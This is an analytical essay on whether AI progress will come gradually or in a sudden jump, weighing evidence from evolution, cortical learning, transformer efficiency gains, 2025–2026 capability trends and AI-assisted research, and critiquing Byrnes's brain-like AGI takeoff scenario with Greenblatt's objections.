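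Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gave only a 30 per cent chance that AI developers continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their systems. They have missed big things before, as when the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. A commenter replied that if Christiano needs both claims to be true, his argument has only a 15 per cent chance of succeeding (0.5 × 0.3), so Ngo should have become much more inclined to expect a fast takeoff. Ngo had changed his view only slightly, because he thought a rebuttal to a rebuttal left out most of what matters. The calculation also treats the two claims as independent, and the remaining 85 per cent would be the chance that Christiano's reply fails, not the chance of a jump in AI.

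Other readers were confused about which side the first question helps. If a small change to a chimpanzee brain brings a huge gain, a small change to an AI system might do the same. Ngo clarified that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in, say, 100,000 years. He then offered a clearer test, in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting the path to be about as abrupt.

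One commenter argued that even a designer as unintelligent as evolution would make smooth progress if it always selected for usefulness. That seems right as long as small improvements are useful. If usefulness stays near zero until several skills are in place, selection cannot favor the early steps, and progress comes in a leap.

### Scale can pay well without a jump

The human case may show that increasing scale brings large gains, but it does not follow that AI will progress in a jump. Suppose, for illustration, that a system's usefulness P depends on its size N as P = N⁴, so that doubling the size makes it 16 times as useful. If developers increase the size by 40 per cent every year, the size doubles about every two years and usefulness grows 3.8-fold each year. This is extremely fast, but each year's gain continues the trend, so there is no jump. Doubling the size overnight would be a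 jump, equal to about two years of progress on that trend. A jump of ten years would take a 29-fold increase at once.

AI Impacts gives a reason to expect gradual increases. The more AI gains from extra hardware, the stronger the incentive for developers to buy it early, so they should already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reaches a given level. Developers of language models have in fact raised scale repeatedly.

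Evolution could not enlarge brains so freely. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, according to *In the Light of Evolution*, so the extra 60 billion or so in a human brain need another 360 kilocalories, which a great ape probably could not spare. Cooking, which makes food yield more energy, may have helped to remove this limit. A sudden fall in the price of computing could remove a similar limit on AI, but the resulting jump would come from the hardware market.

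Yudkowsky imagines another route, in which a project gets a human-like design working and then makes it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors. This would be a jump if the first version were small and cheap. Christiano thinks that is unlikely, because he expects the industry to be investing enormous sums by then, leaving little room for anyone to multiply their spending. Ngo adds that a new insight may help more when computing power is plentiful, so one found late could bring a larger jump than the same insight found early. This would require AI to be missing an important insight, though, and the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains is not evidence that AI is missing one.

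## Deep learning as a test of general learning

None of the brain studies isolated a learning rule, but engineers know exactly which rules their artificial learners use. In *How uniform is the neocortex?*, Alex Zhu treated the success of these learners as evidence about the brain. He had once thought that recognising images, producing speech and judging positions in the board game Go might each need separate, perhaps very complex machinery. By 2020, deep learning had matched or beaten people at all three with one general method, which trains a large artificial network on a great deal of data by gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the network's errors. Zhu inferred that simple general learners exist, which makes it more plausible that the cortex uses one throughout.

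### From Go to the cortex

Go surprised him most. A picture of a cat still shows a cat if a few pixels change, but moving one stone can turn a winning position into a losing one, and a good player's feel for a position condenses a lot of strategic reasoning. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero also searched through future moves, so Zhu looked at how well its network played without searching. It had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale. An earlier program, AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion 5–0, had 3,144. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker one's expected score is

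1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

so the bare network should have taken about 37 per cent of the points from AlphaGo Fan. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The general method had learned the intuition, but a search procedure that engineers designed by hand added more than 2,000 points. A brain could similarly combine a general learner with specialised parts.

There is a limit to how far this should change anyone's view of the cortex. Let e be the probability that simple general learners exist at all, and u the probability that the cortex runs one if they do. The probability that the cortex runs one is then e·u. Someone who began with e = 0.5 and u = 0.4 gave it 20 per cent. Deep learning pushes e close to 1, which raises the figure to 40 per cent, but it can't go any higher unless u changes too, and that depends on how alike networks and brains are. Zhu accepts this. He does not claim that the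 cortex does what artificial networks do, and he thinks his argument is only as strong as the resemblance between artificial and human intuition. (He considers the resemblance deep.)

The "one method" of 2020 was also less uniform than it sounds. Zhu explains in a footnote that engineers took tools from a standard kit, adapted them to the task, chose an objective and adjusted the details. Networks that share a learning rule but have a different layout for each task are closer to the shared-template reading than the single-algorithm reading. Later systems have needed less tailoring, because one design, the transformer, can handle text, images and sound.

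### How alike are networks and brains?

Zhu notes that many unsupervised learning algorithms find much the same patterns in images and sounds as the primary sensory areas do. This is evidence that the algorithms resemble the cortex, but only for perception. Since Saxe and co-authors got similar results from several algorithms, the match may reflect the structure of images and sounds more than the cortex's learning rule.

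Brains and language models may be similar at the broader level of learning objectives, even if their learning rules differ. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He treats prediction and compression as equivalent, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol to which the model gave probability p. For example, a word given a 1 in 8 chance takes 3 bits to store. The cortex also learns by reducing prediction errors if the predictive coding account is right.

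Artificial networks and the brain do seem to learn by different rules. Artificial networks usually use backpropagation, which passes error signals back through every later layer to calculate how much each connection contributed to the final error. Hebb's rule uses only the activity of the two cells that a connection joins. Nobody has shown that the cortex runs backpropagation, although predictive coding can approximate it with local signals.

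Networks also need far more data than children do. A child who hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 110 million words by the age of ten. According to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, trained mostly on about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 60 times as many words as the child hears. Patel and Han mention hundreds of trillions of tokens for recent models, and even 100 trillion is nearly 700,000 times what the child hears.

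The true gap is smaller. Developers train models on far more text than would make the best use of their computing power, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. Patel and Han put this excess at up to 100 times, but dividing by the full 100 still leaves a gap of almost 7,000 times. Models also learn many languages and much of what people have written down, while a child also learns by seeing, touching and moving. The rest of the gap might mean that the cortex has a better learning rule, which would fit Byrnes's view that a better algorithm is still missing. It might also mean that inherited wiring gives children a head start, as Zador argues. Either explanation would mean that current networks are not very close copies of the cortex.

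Zhu conjectures that disagreement about this likeness explains much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote before deep learning took off that networks might replicate the function of the cortex, and he began predicting in 2009 that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thought that deep learning was incapable of real perception and that AGI was more than a century away. AI's progress since then has been much closer to what Legg expected. But this progress mostly shows how far a general method can go, and the cortex could still work quite differently.

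### The transformer as a test case

AI researchers found a very general method in the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Before then, leading translation systems often used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. A transformer lets each word draw directly on the others, with weights that depend on their content, so it can process a whole passage at once.

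The transformer's inventors tested it on translation, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's output matches human translations. From English to German it scored 28.4, two points above the earlier record of 26.4. The winning system of 2014 had scored 20.7, so the record had been rising by almost two points a year, and the transformer added about a year's worth of progress. From English to French it beat the earlier record by only half a point, 41.8 to 41.3. A smaller version, though, scored 27.3 in German with about a sixth of the computing that the best earlier single network had needed to score 26.0.

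The transformer looks like a bigger break when measured by the computing it saved. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. They estimated that, at 2017 levels of computing, a transformer could match an LSTM with 1/77 of the computing. Computing budgets for training notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so this 77-fold gain equals about three years of budget growth (ln 77 / ln 4.1 ≈ 3.1). However, they compared the transformer with a plain LSTM, and the best translation systems of 2017 had already improved on that, which probably explains part of the difference between one year and three.

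Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the individual changes they tested on a small transformer gave a gain of less than twofold. Together with the switch from LSTMs, these changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. By extrapolating to the larger models of 2023, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data contributed a factor of 3.7. Those two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

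So two ideas did most of the work, which sounds like support for a jump. But their benefits arrived gradually, because they grew with scale. Suppose that the reducible part of a network's error falls as C^(−α) under the old design and C^(−β) under the new one, with β larger than α. The gain then grows as

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponent 1 − α/β were 0.25 and budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, the gain from one unchanged invention would grow by 42 per cent a year, or more than eightfold in six years. To anyone tracking efficiency, this growth would look like the result of a steady supply of new ideas.

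The same arithmetic supports Ngo's point about insights found late. Developers still using plain LSTMs in 2023 would have gained a factor of about 350 at once, equal to four years of budget growth. The figure is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable connections).

Better data also account for much of the progress. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public data from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change in design. They also think later designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs workable, which a test on small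 models would miss.

Magic, an AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that many small improvements compounded to make its training more than ten times as efficient as that of the leading open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that, across the industry, the computing needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

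Algorithms in older fields mostly improved in small steps too. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Grace, which covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving and found fairly smooth progress on the scale of years. The transformer's improvement in translation scores fits this pattern better than its reduction in computing does. It did not take AI from weak to superhuman in one step on either measure.

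### The record to late 2026

AI's progress since 2025 has sometimes looked like a jump. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

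Percentages exaggerate speed in the middle of the range, so log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a fairer scale. On this scale, the score rose from −2.9 to 3.7. An AI that improved by the same amount on it each month would score 18 per cent after three months, 48 after six, 79 after nine and 94 after twelve. Steady improvement could therefore produce a rise like this. The benchmark is also too new to have an earlier trend to compare the rise with.

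Longer records are more useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), discussed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, combines many benchmarks into one score. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. This length is called the model's time horizon, and *METR Time Horizons* covers the early-2026 update to the estimates. There is also a record of loss for OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

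| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | Trend before April 2024 | Trend after April 2024 | 1.9-fold |
| METR time horizon | Doubled every 7 months | Doubled every 3.5 months | 2-fold |
| OpenAI's loss | Fell by 0.022 a year | Fell by 0.156 a year from February 2026 | 7.1-fold |

All three are changes in slope. On the first two, capability has been improving about twice as fast since 2024 as before, although Epoch AI, citing an earlier version of METR's data, puts the speed-up for time horizons at only 40 per cent. The change coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

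Zhu lists reinforcement learning among the tools from the 1990s or earlier that became powerful when engineers used far more computing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes one measure on which progress did not speed up, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. If so, the speed-up depends partly on what developers train for, and is less general than one from a better learning algorithm would be.

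Benchmarks may also overstate AI's abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. This gap affects estimates of how capable AI is more than estimates of whether its progress has sped up. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal task lengths grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

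### The fall in OpenAI's loss

The sevenfold change in loss is the most dramatic figure. Loss here means log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability p to "chocolate", and the loss is the average of −ln p over every token in a text. A loss of L therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the correct token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Those losses correspond to probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, so modest gains in prediction evidently accompanied large gains in ability.

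On AI Impacts' measure, nine months at the new pace lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. But the old pace may be a poor basis for comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from work done after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

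A commenter on the forum LessWrong offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to the commenter, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated while raising the scale. The average over a longer period gives this some support. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, the loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the old pace rather than seven times it.

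The measurement is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own range is four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI used little test data and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Anthropic published its own curve in December, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly.

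If a new algorithm had suddenly made OpenAI's models much more intelligent, the broad capability measures should have started rising faster at the same time. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index did. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them better can improve benchmark scores without changing the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain. Loss is therefore a poor measure of overall ability, although it measures one part of training well.

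It is also unclear how much of the 2026 fall in losses came from larger training runs rather than better methods. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two. Without that plot, the curve could reflect a new algorithm but is not evidence of one.

### AI as a researcher

AI systems now do part of the research themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed unaided 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

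METR examined how much this has helped Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It found that AI-assisted research probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

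*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog thread begun in 2024, offers a rival account. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If automated research had added a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally were, and they are not. Anthropic may simply have got its boost from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. This is a serious challenge to METR's view of the cause, though METR saw evidence that the blogger did not.

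Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing and organisational investment.

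Yet in November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to stay on its old trend. The index is better evidence about speed than an interview remark, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without AI's help.

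The records show that capability began improving about twice as fast at two leading companies and kept improving at a steady pace at a third. Reinforcement learning, more computing and better data explain much of the acceleration, and automated research probably explains a growing share. No public evidence points to a new algorithm as important as the transformer, but companies now keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders could miss one.

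The scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues found partly determines whether automated research can keep speeding up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms only help if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips.

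Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects a smaller effect. Suppose a company's 2026 algorithms, using three times its 2025 computing, match what its 2025 algorithms would have achieved with ten times the 2025 amount. The new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient, but the gain might be only 2.5-fold if the company tested them with the 2025 amount. In this invented example, holding computing fixed lowers the logarithm of the gain by about a quarter, which slows the feedback from AI to AI research without ending it. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson adds that Anthropic's twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing would hold research back. A shortage could still do so later, as AI takes over more of the work and uses chips that experiments also need.

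## The argument that an undiscovered cortical algorithm would bring a jump

No recent publicly known algorithm has been as important to AI progress as the transformer, but some researchers expect one and think it will resemble whatever the cortex does. Their argument predates deep learning's success. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one small AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

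### Insight or content

Yudkowsky thought that an AI's power depends mostly on its architecture, and that a few deep insights about architecture could put a small team far ahead of everyone else. He pointed to the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people, as he did again in 2021. He added that an AI good enough at programming could improve its own design, and that each improvement would help it find the next. He expected the decisive part of this process to take weeks or hours, not years.

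Hanson replied that minds are powerful because they contain a lot of content, meaning facts, skills and specialised tools that build up slowly. He therefore admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had been typing common-sense knowledge into a computer since 1984. He also expected AI developers to buy and copy one another's components, as firms do in other industries, which would keep any one project from getting very far ahead. Yudkowsky doubted that one AI system could make much use of content from another with a different architecture.

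The record of deep learning partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Cyc never led to general AI, while language models learned far more common sense with one general method, which favours Yudkowsky. But that method needed an enormous amount of human writing, better data has contributed a great deal to its progress since, and no company has pulled far ahead of its rivals. Hanson looks right on those points. The best evidence for Yudkowsky is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone and passed the best human players within days, though Go is a small domain that a computer can simulate perfectly.

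### Byrnes's version

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a scenario much like Yudkowsky's. He expects a small group to go from an obscure research project to superintelligence within two years. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He acknowledges that his view is unpopular, and estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect large language models to lead to superintelligence along a smooth path.

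He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins with random connections. It has about 100 million repeating units, and the many theories of what their layers do contradict one another. He reasons that a complete and correct theory would let programmers build a simulation that could see, talk and run a company. Because existing simulations are toys, he concludes that a very powerful learning algorithm must remain undiscovered.

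The lack of a good theory of the cortex does not prove that its learning rule is unfamiliar. Engineers know how they train a language model but still cannot explain most of what goes on inside it. One commenter on the post similarly argues that we might not recognise a known algorithm in biological tissue. The commenter quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also notes that several rival designs now perform about as well as the transformer without clearly beating it. This suggests that they share a bottleneck, although the bottleneck could be the whole approach, as Byrnes would say.

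Byrnes has a second argument for readers who reject cortical uniformity. He points out that the whole brain's design has to fit in a small genome and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets. This supports a simple algorithm less strongly than he needs. A genome has room for a separate circuit in every cortical area, as the estimate of 6 megabytes for 180 circuits showed, and researchers could take a very long time to work out a design of that size.

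### What language models are supposed to lack

Byrnes uses the term AGI only for systems that can carry out large projects alone, such as writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. He thinks language models will never do this, however much their developers add to them.

Byrnes traces the limit to imitation. If a phrase keeps appearing in a certain context in the training data, a model learns to produce it in that context. A person who hears something puzzling is more likely to ask what it means. Imitation gives a model useful abilities quickly, but he thinks it naturally tops out at what people already know. To get further, developers have to add computing power and a lot of tedious engineering.

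A human brain needs no such engineering. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets noticeably better within hours. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI would likewise learn a new job without first being adapted to it. Economists tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new job, and many AI researchers assume that other AI systems will do the adapting.

This describes a general learner well, but it is not an argument that language models cannot become one. Byrnes acknowledges that he states that belief without defending it. Reinforcement learning also rewards models for succeeding, not just for copying, so they are not necessarily limited to the level of the text they learned from.

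### How little computing it might take

His next claim is that a brain-like AI could reach human level on something like one gaming graphics card, even during training. He puts the requirement at a thousandth of the computing that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use a bit more hardware than one card, perhaps ten H100s, which are data-centre chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need

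2 × 10²² / (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 23 days at full speed, which roughly agrees with the couple of weeks he expects training to last.

The estimate rests on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. Another commenter puts the computing in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure. That much computing would cost about $200,000, and even this is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. If Byrnes is even roughly right, tens of thousands of groups already have the necessary hardware, and whoever finds the algorithm will not have to wait for more.

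### Why the useful part would come last

Byrnes doesn't expect the algorithm to be easy to find, but he expects nearly all of the work to come before it does anything impressive. He guesses that once a system is clearly relevant to AGI, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the equivalent figure for language models in the millions.

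Byrnes expects a jump mainly because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, which should leave researchers little to add once they have it working. He adds that a brain-like system could not gain human ability by imitating people. It would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and whatever let it reach human level should let it keep improving. Its developers could also give it more neurons than a person has, run it faster, or copy it. Because language models have raised the standard for what counts as impressive, a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do something they cannot. By then, he thinks, it will be almost complete.

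The difference from Yudkowsky shows up in a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

People who expect language models to take off quickly usually think that the models will strongly resist improvement (high recalcitrance), but that AI researchers will supply enough effort (optimisation power) to overcome this. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so the takeoff would be sharp even if effort never rose. Yudkowsky gave self-improvement a large role in takeoff. Byrnes replies that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research will already be excellent at everything else, so the critical part of the takeoff will be over.

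### Why has nobody found it?

Christiano's usual objection is that if a far better method existed, somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but lists some exceptions that people could have come up with years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. None of these had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it, so they are poor comparisons with AI. Judea Pearl's simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect is a better comparison, because it cleared up decades of confusion among people who were trying hard.

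His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes pointed out that this did not mean the proof had to be complicated, since many proofs are elegant once somebody finds them.

The example can now be checked against an actual proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge also tried to produce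 a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. The length of this first proof counts only slightly against Byrnes's analogy, because a short proof may still exist and mathematicians often simplify proofs after finding them.

Who found the proof matters more. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Code libraries don't make such suggestions, but Byrnes predicted that language models would help find the next kind of AI only in the way that code libraries and online paper archives do.

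His own estimate of the computing power required makes this prediction harder to defend. If a full training run needs only ten chips, a company with a million chips could have AI agents test a hundred thousand candidate algorithms at once. The best reply is that the agents would have little to guide their search. A proof checker can confirm each step of a proof, but if partial versions of the cortical algorithm achieve almost nothing, the agents could not tell which candidates were close to working. The same assumption would help explain why people have not found the algorithm.

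Byrnes adds that he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, because he is worried about what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone who works on safety, but who makes the discovery matters for a forecast. AI systems capable of inventing a new kind of AI would already have changed the world a good deal, so the discovery would be a smaller step.

### Weaker versions first

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed criticism of *Foom & Doom 1* in a series of comments. He expects developers to have a crude, inefficient version of any new method before they have a good one. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Modern language models also have a simple core, which he thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, but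 they took many years to develop.

Greenblatt also questions how quickly a learner gets through the human range. He measures ability in standard deviations among human players of Go. A skilled player might be 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, a distance of 5.5. If each tenfold increase in computing adds s standard deviations, covering that distance takes

10^(5.5/s)

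times as much computing. Greenblatt estimates that s was between 2 and 4 for AlphaZero. At s = 3 the factor is about 70. For AI in general he expects s to be nearer 1.2 around the level of top human experts, which gives a factor of almost 40,000.

How long this would take depends on how much computing the first working version needs. If it needs Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations, a 40,000-fold increase brings the total to 8 × 10²⁶, which a large AI company could afford. If it needs a thousand times more, the total is 8 × 10²⁹, and developers would have to wait for better chips or algorithms. The prediction of a sharp takeoff therefore depends heavily on Byrnes's claim about computing, which is one of the claims he supports least in the post.

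His general reply to people who expect a smooth takeoff is that something would have to hold progress back at each stage, and he can't think of anything that would let a system do impressive work yet keep it from becoming superintelligent for hundreds of person-years of research. He adds that researchers who got stuck could look up the brain's tricks in the 100,000 or so existing neuroscience papers. Greenblatt thinks the bottleneck could be efficiency, because he expects it to take a while to get from a system that needs a thousand times more computing than a human brain to one that needs the same amount. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that the remaining problems would be solved as soon as someone had an outline of how the brain works. That seems right, because papers on cortical wiring give conflicting accounts of the basic circuit, and very few of them measure a learning rule.

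### Evolution and the steam engine

Another commenter supports Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there were 20 parts, engineers who had found some of them should already have something that works, perhaps an AGI that is very expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker.

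A third commenter answers that engineers need not find the parts in the order they evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine from cruder machines that also worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This is a good answer if engineers plan to copy the brain, but it is less convincing if they design by trial and error, as most AI researchers do, because they keep the changes that help.

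Byrnes's own reply is that the argument does not touch his claim. A half-finished brain algorithm might be good enough for a rat and still do nothing that a language model cannot do better. That is probably true, but it also limits the size of the jump. Let S be the ability of the finished system, A the ability of the best language models when it arrives, and r the yearly improvement in those models. The jump is then worth

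(S − A)/r

years of progress. Suppose the gap is 30 points and language models gain 3 points a year, which makes it a ten-year jump. If their pace doubles to 6 points and the discovery comes two years later, the gap has shrunk to 18 points and the jump to three years. Each year that the new algorithm fails to appear, progress in language models makes its eventual arrival less of a break with the trend. Byrnes can escape this only for abilities that language models never acquire, which is why so much depends on his belief that they have a permanent gap.

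### The history of language models as evidence

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to the post that refers readers to a later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). In it he asks whether a new machine-learning method soon comes close to its best possible efficiency or keeps improving by orders of magnitude over thousands of person-years. If it soon comes close, a brain-like method should have little room to improve once it works. He associates this view with Christiano, who reaches the opposite conclusions about takeoff.

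Drawing largely on Gundlach and colleagues, he concludes that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have made training perhaps ten times as efficient, or about 30 per cent better each year. (An earlier version of the essay said three to five times, and he raised the figure after readers objected.) As a check he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, where GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He suggests that the roughly 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

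| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Cheaper hardware and better data therefore account for most of it. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need very little computing power and not to depend on training data for its abilities, so he thinks most of what slowed language models would not apply to it.

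He fairly describes the evidence as not terribly strong. His tenfold figure leaves out reinforcement learning, tool use and the methods that let models handle long documents, because he could not express them as efficiency gains. Those changes were much of what turned a text predictor into an agent that can finish a day's programming. A brain-like system might need just as many additions that cannot be measured as efficiency gains. The two differences he relies on, little data and little computing, are predictions about a system that nobody has built.

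### Mixing the two methods

Greenblatt's other main objection is that developers would not keep the new method separate. They could attach an early version to a language model, or train it on far more human text than any person reads, and sell the result. The new method would then add to the existing trend for a while before replacing it.

Byrnes doubts that the parts would combine well. He imagines giving a woman a brain module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation, and thinks it would interfere with her understanding. He also thinks developers of language models already know about the brain's other components, such as learning from rewards, and use them where they help. In his view, they lack the cortex's algorithm, and he does not believe they can add it to their models.

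The module is a rather unfair test, since nobody would design a hybrid like that. A model can predict what people would say, learn from the prediction and still do something else. Go also provides a precedent for mixing imitation with other kinds of learning. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and the version that learned without them came later. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies a period in which language models do a large share of human work, followed over a year or two by a successor that uses vast computing resources to beat the best people. That would be fast, but very different from the brain-in-a-basement scenario.

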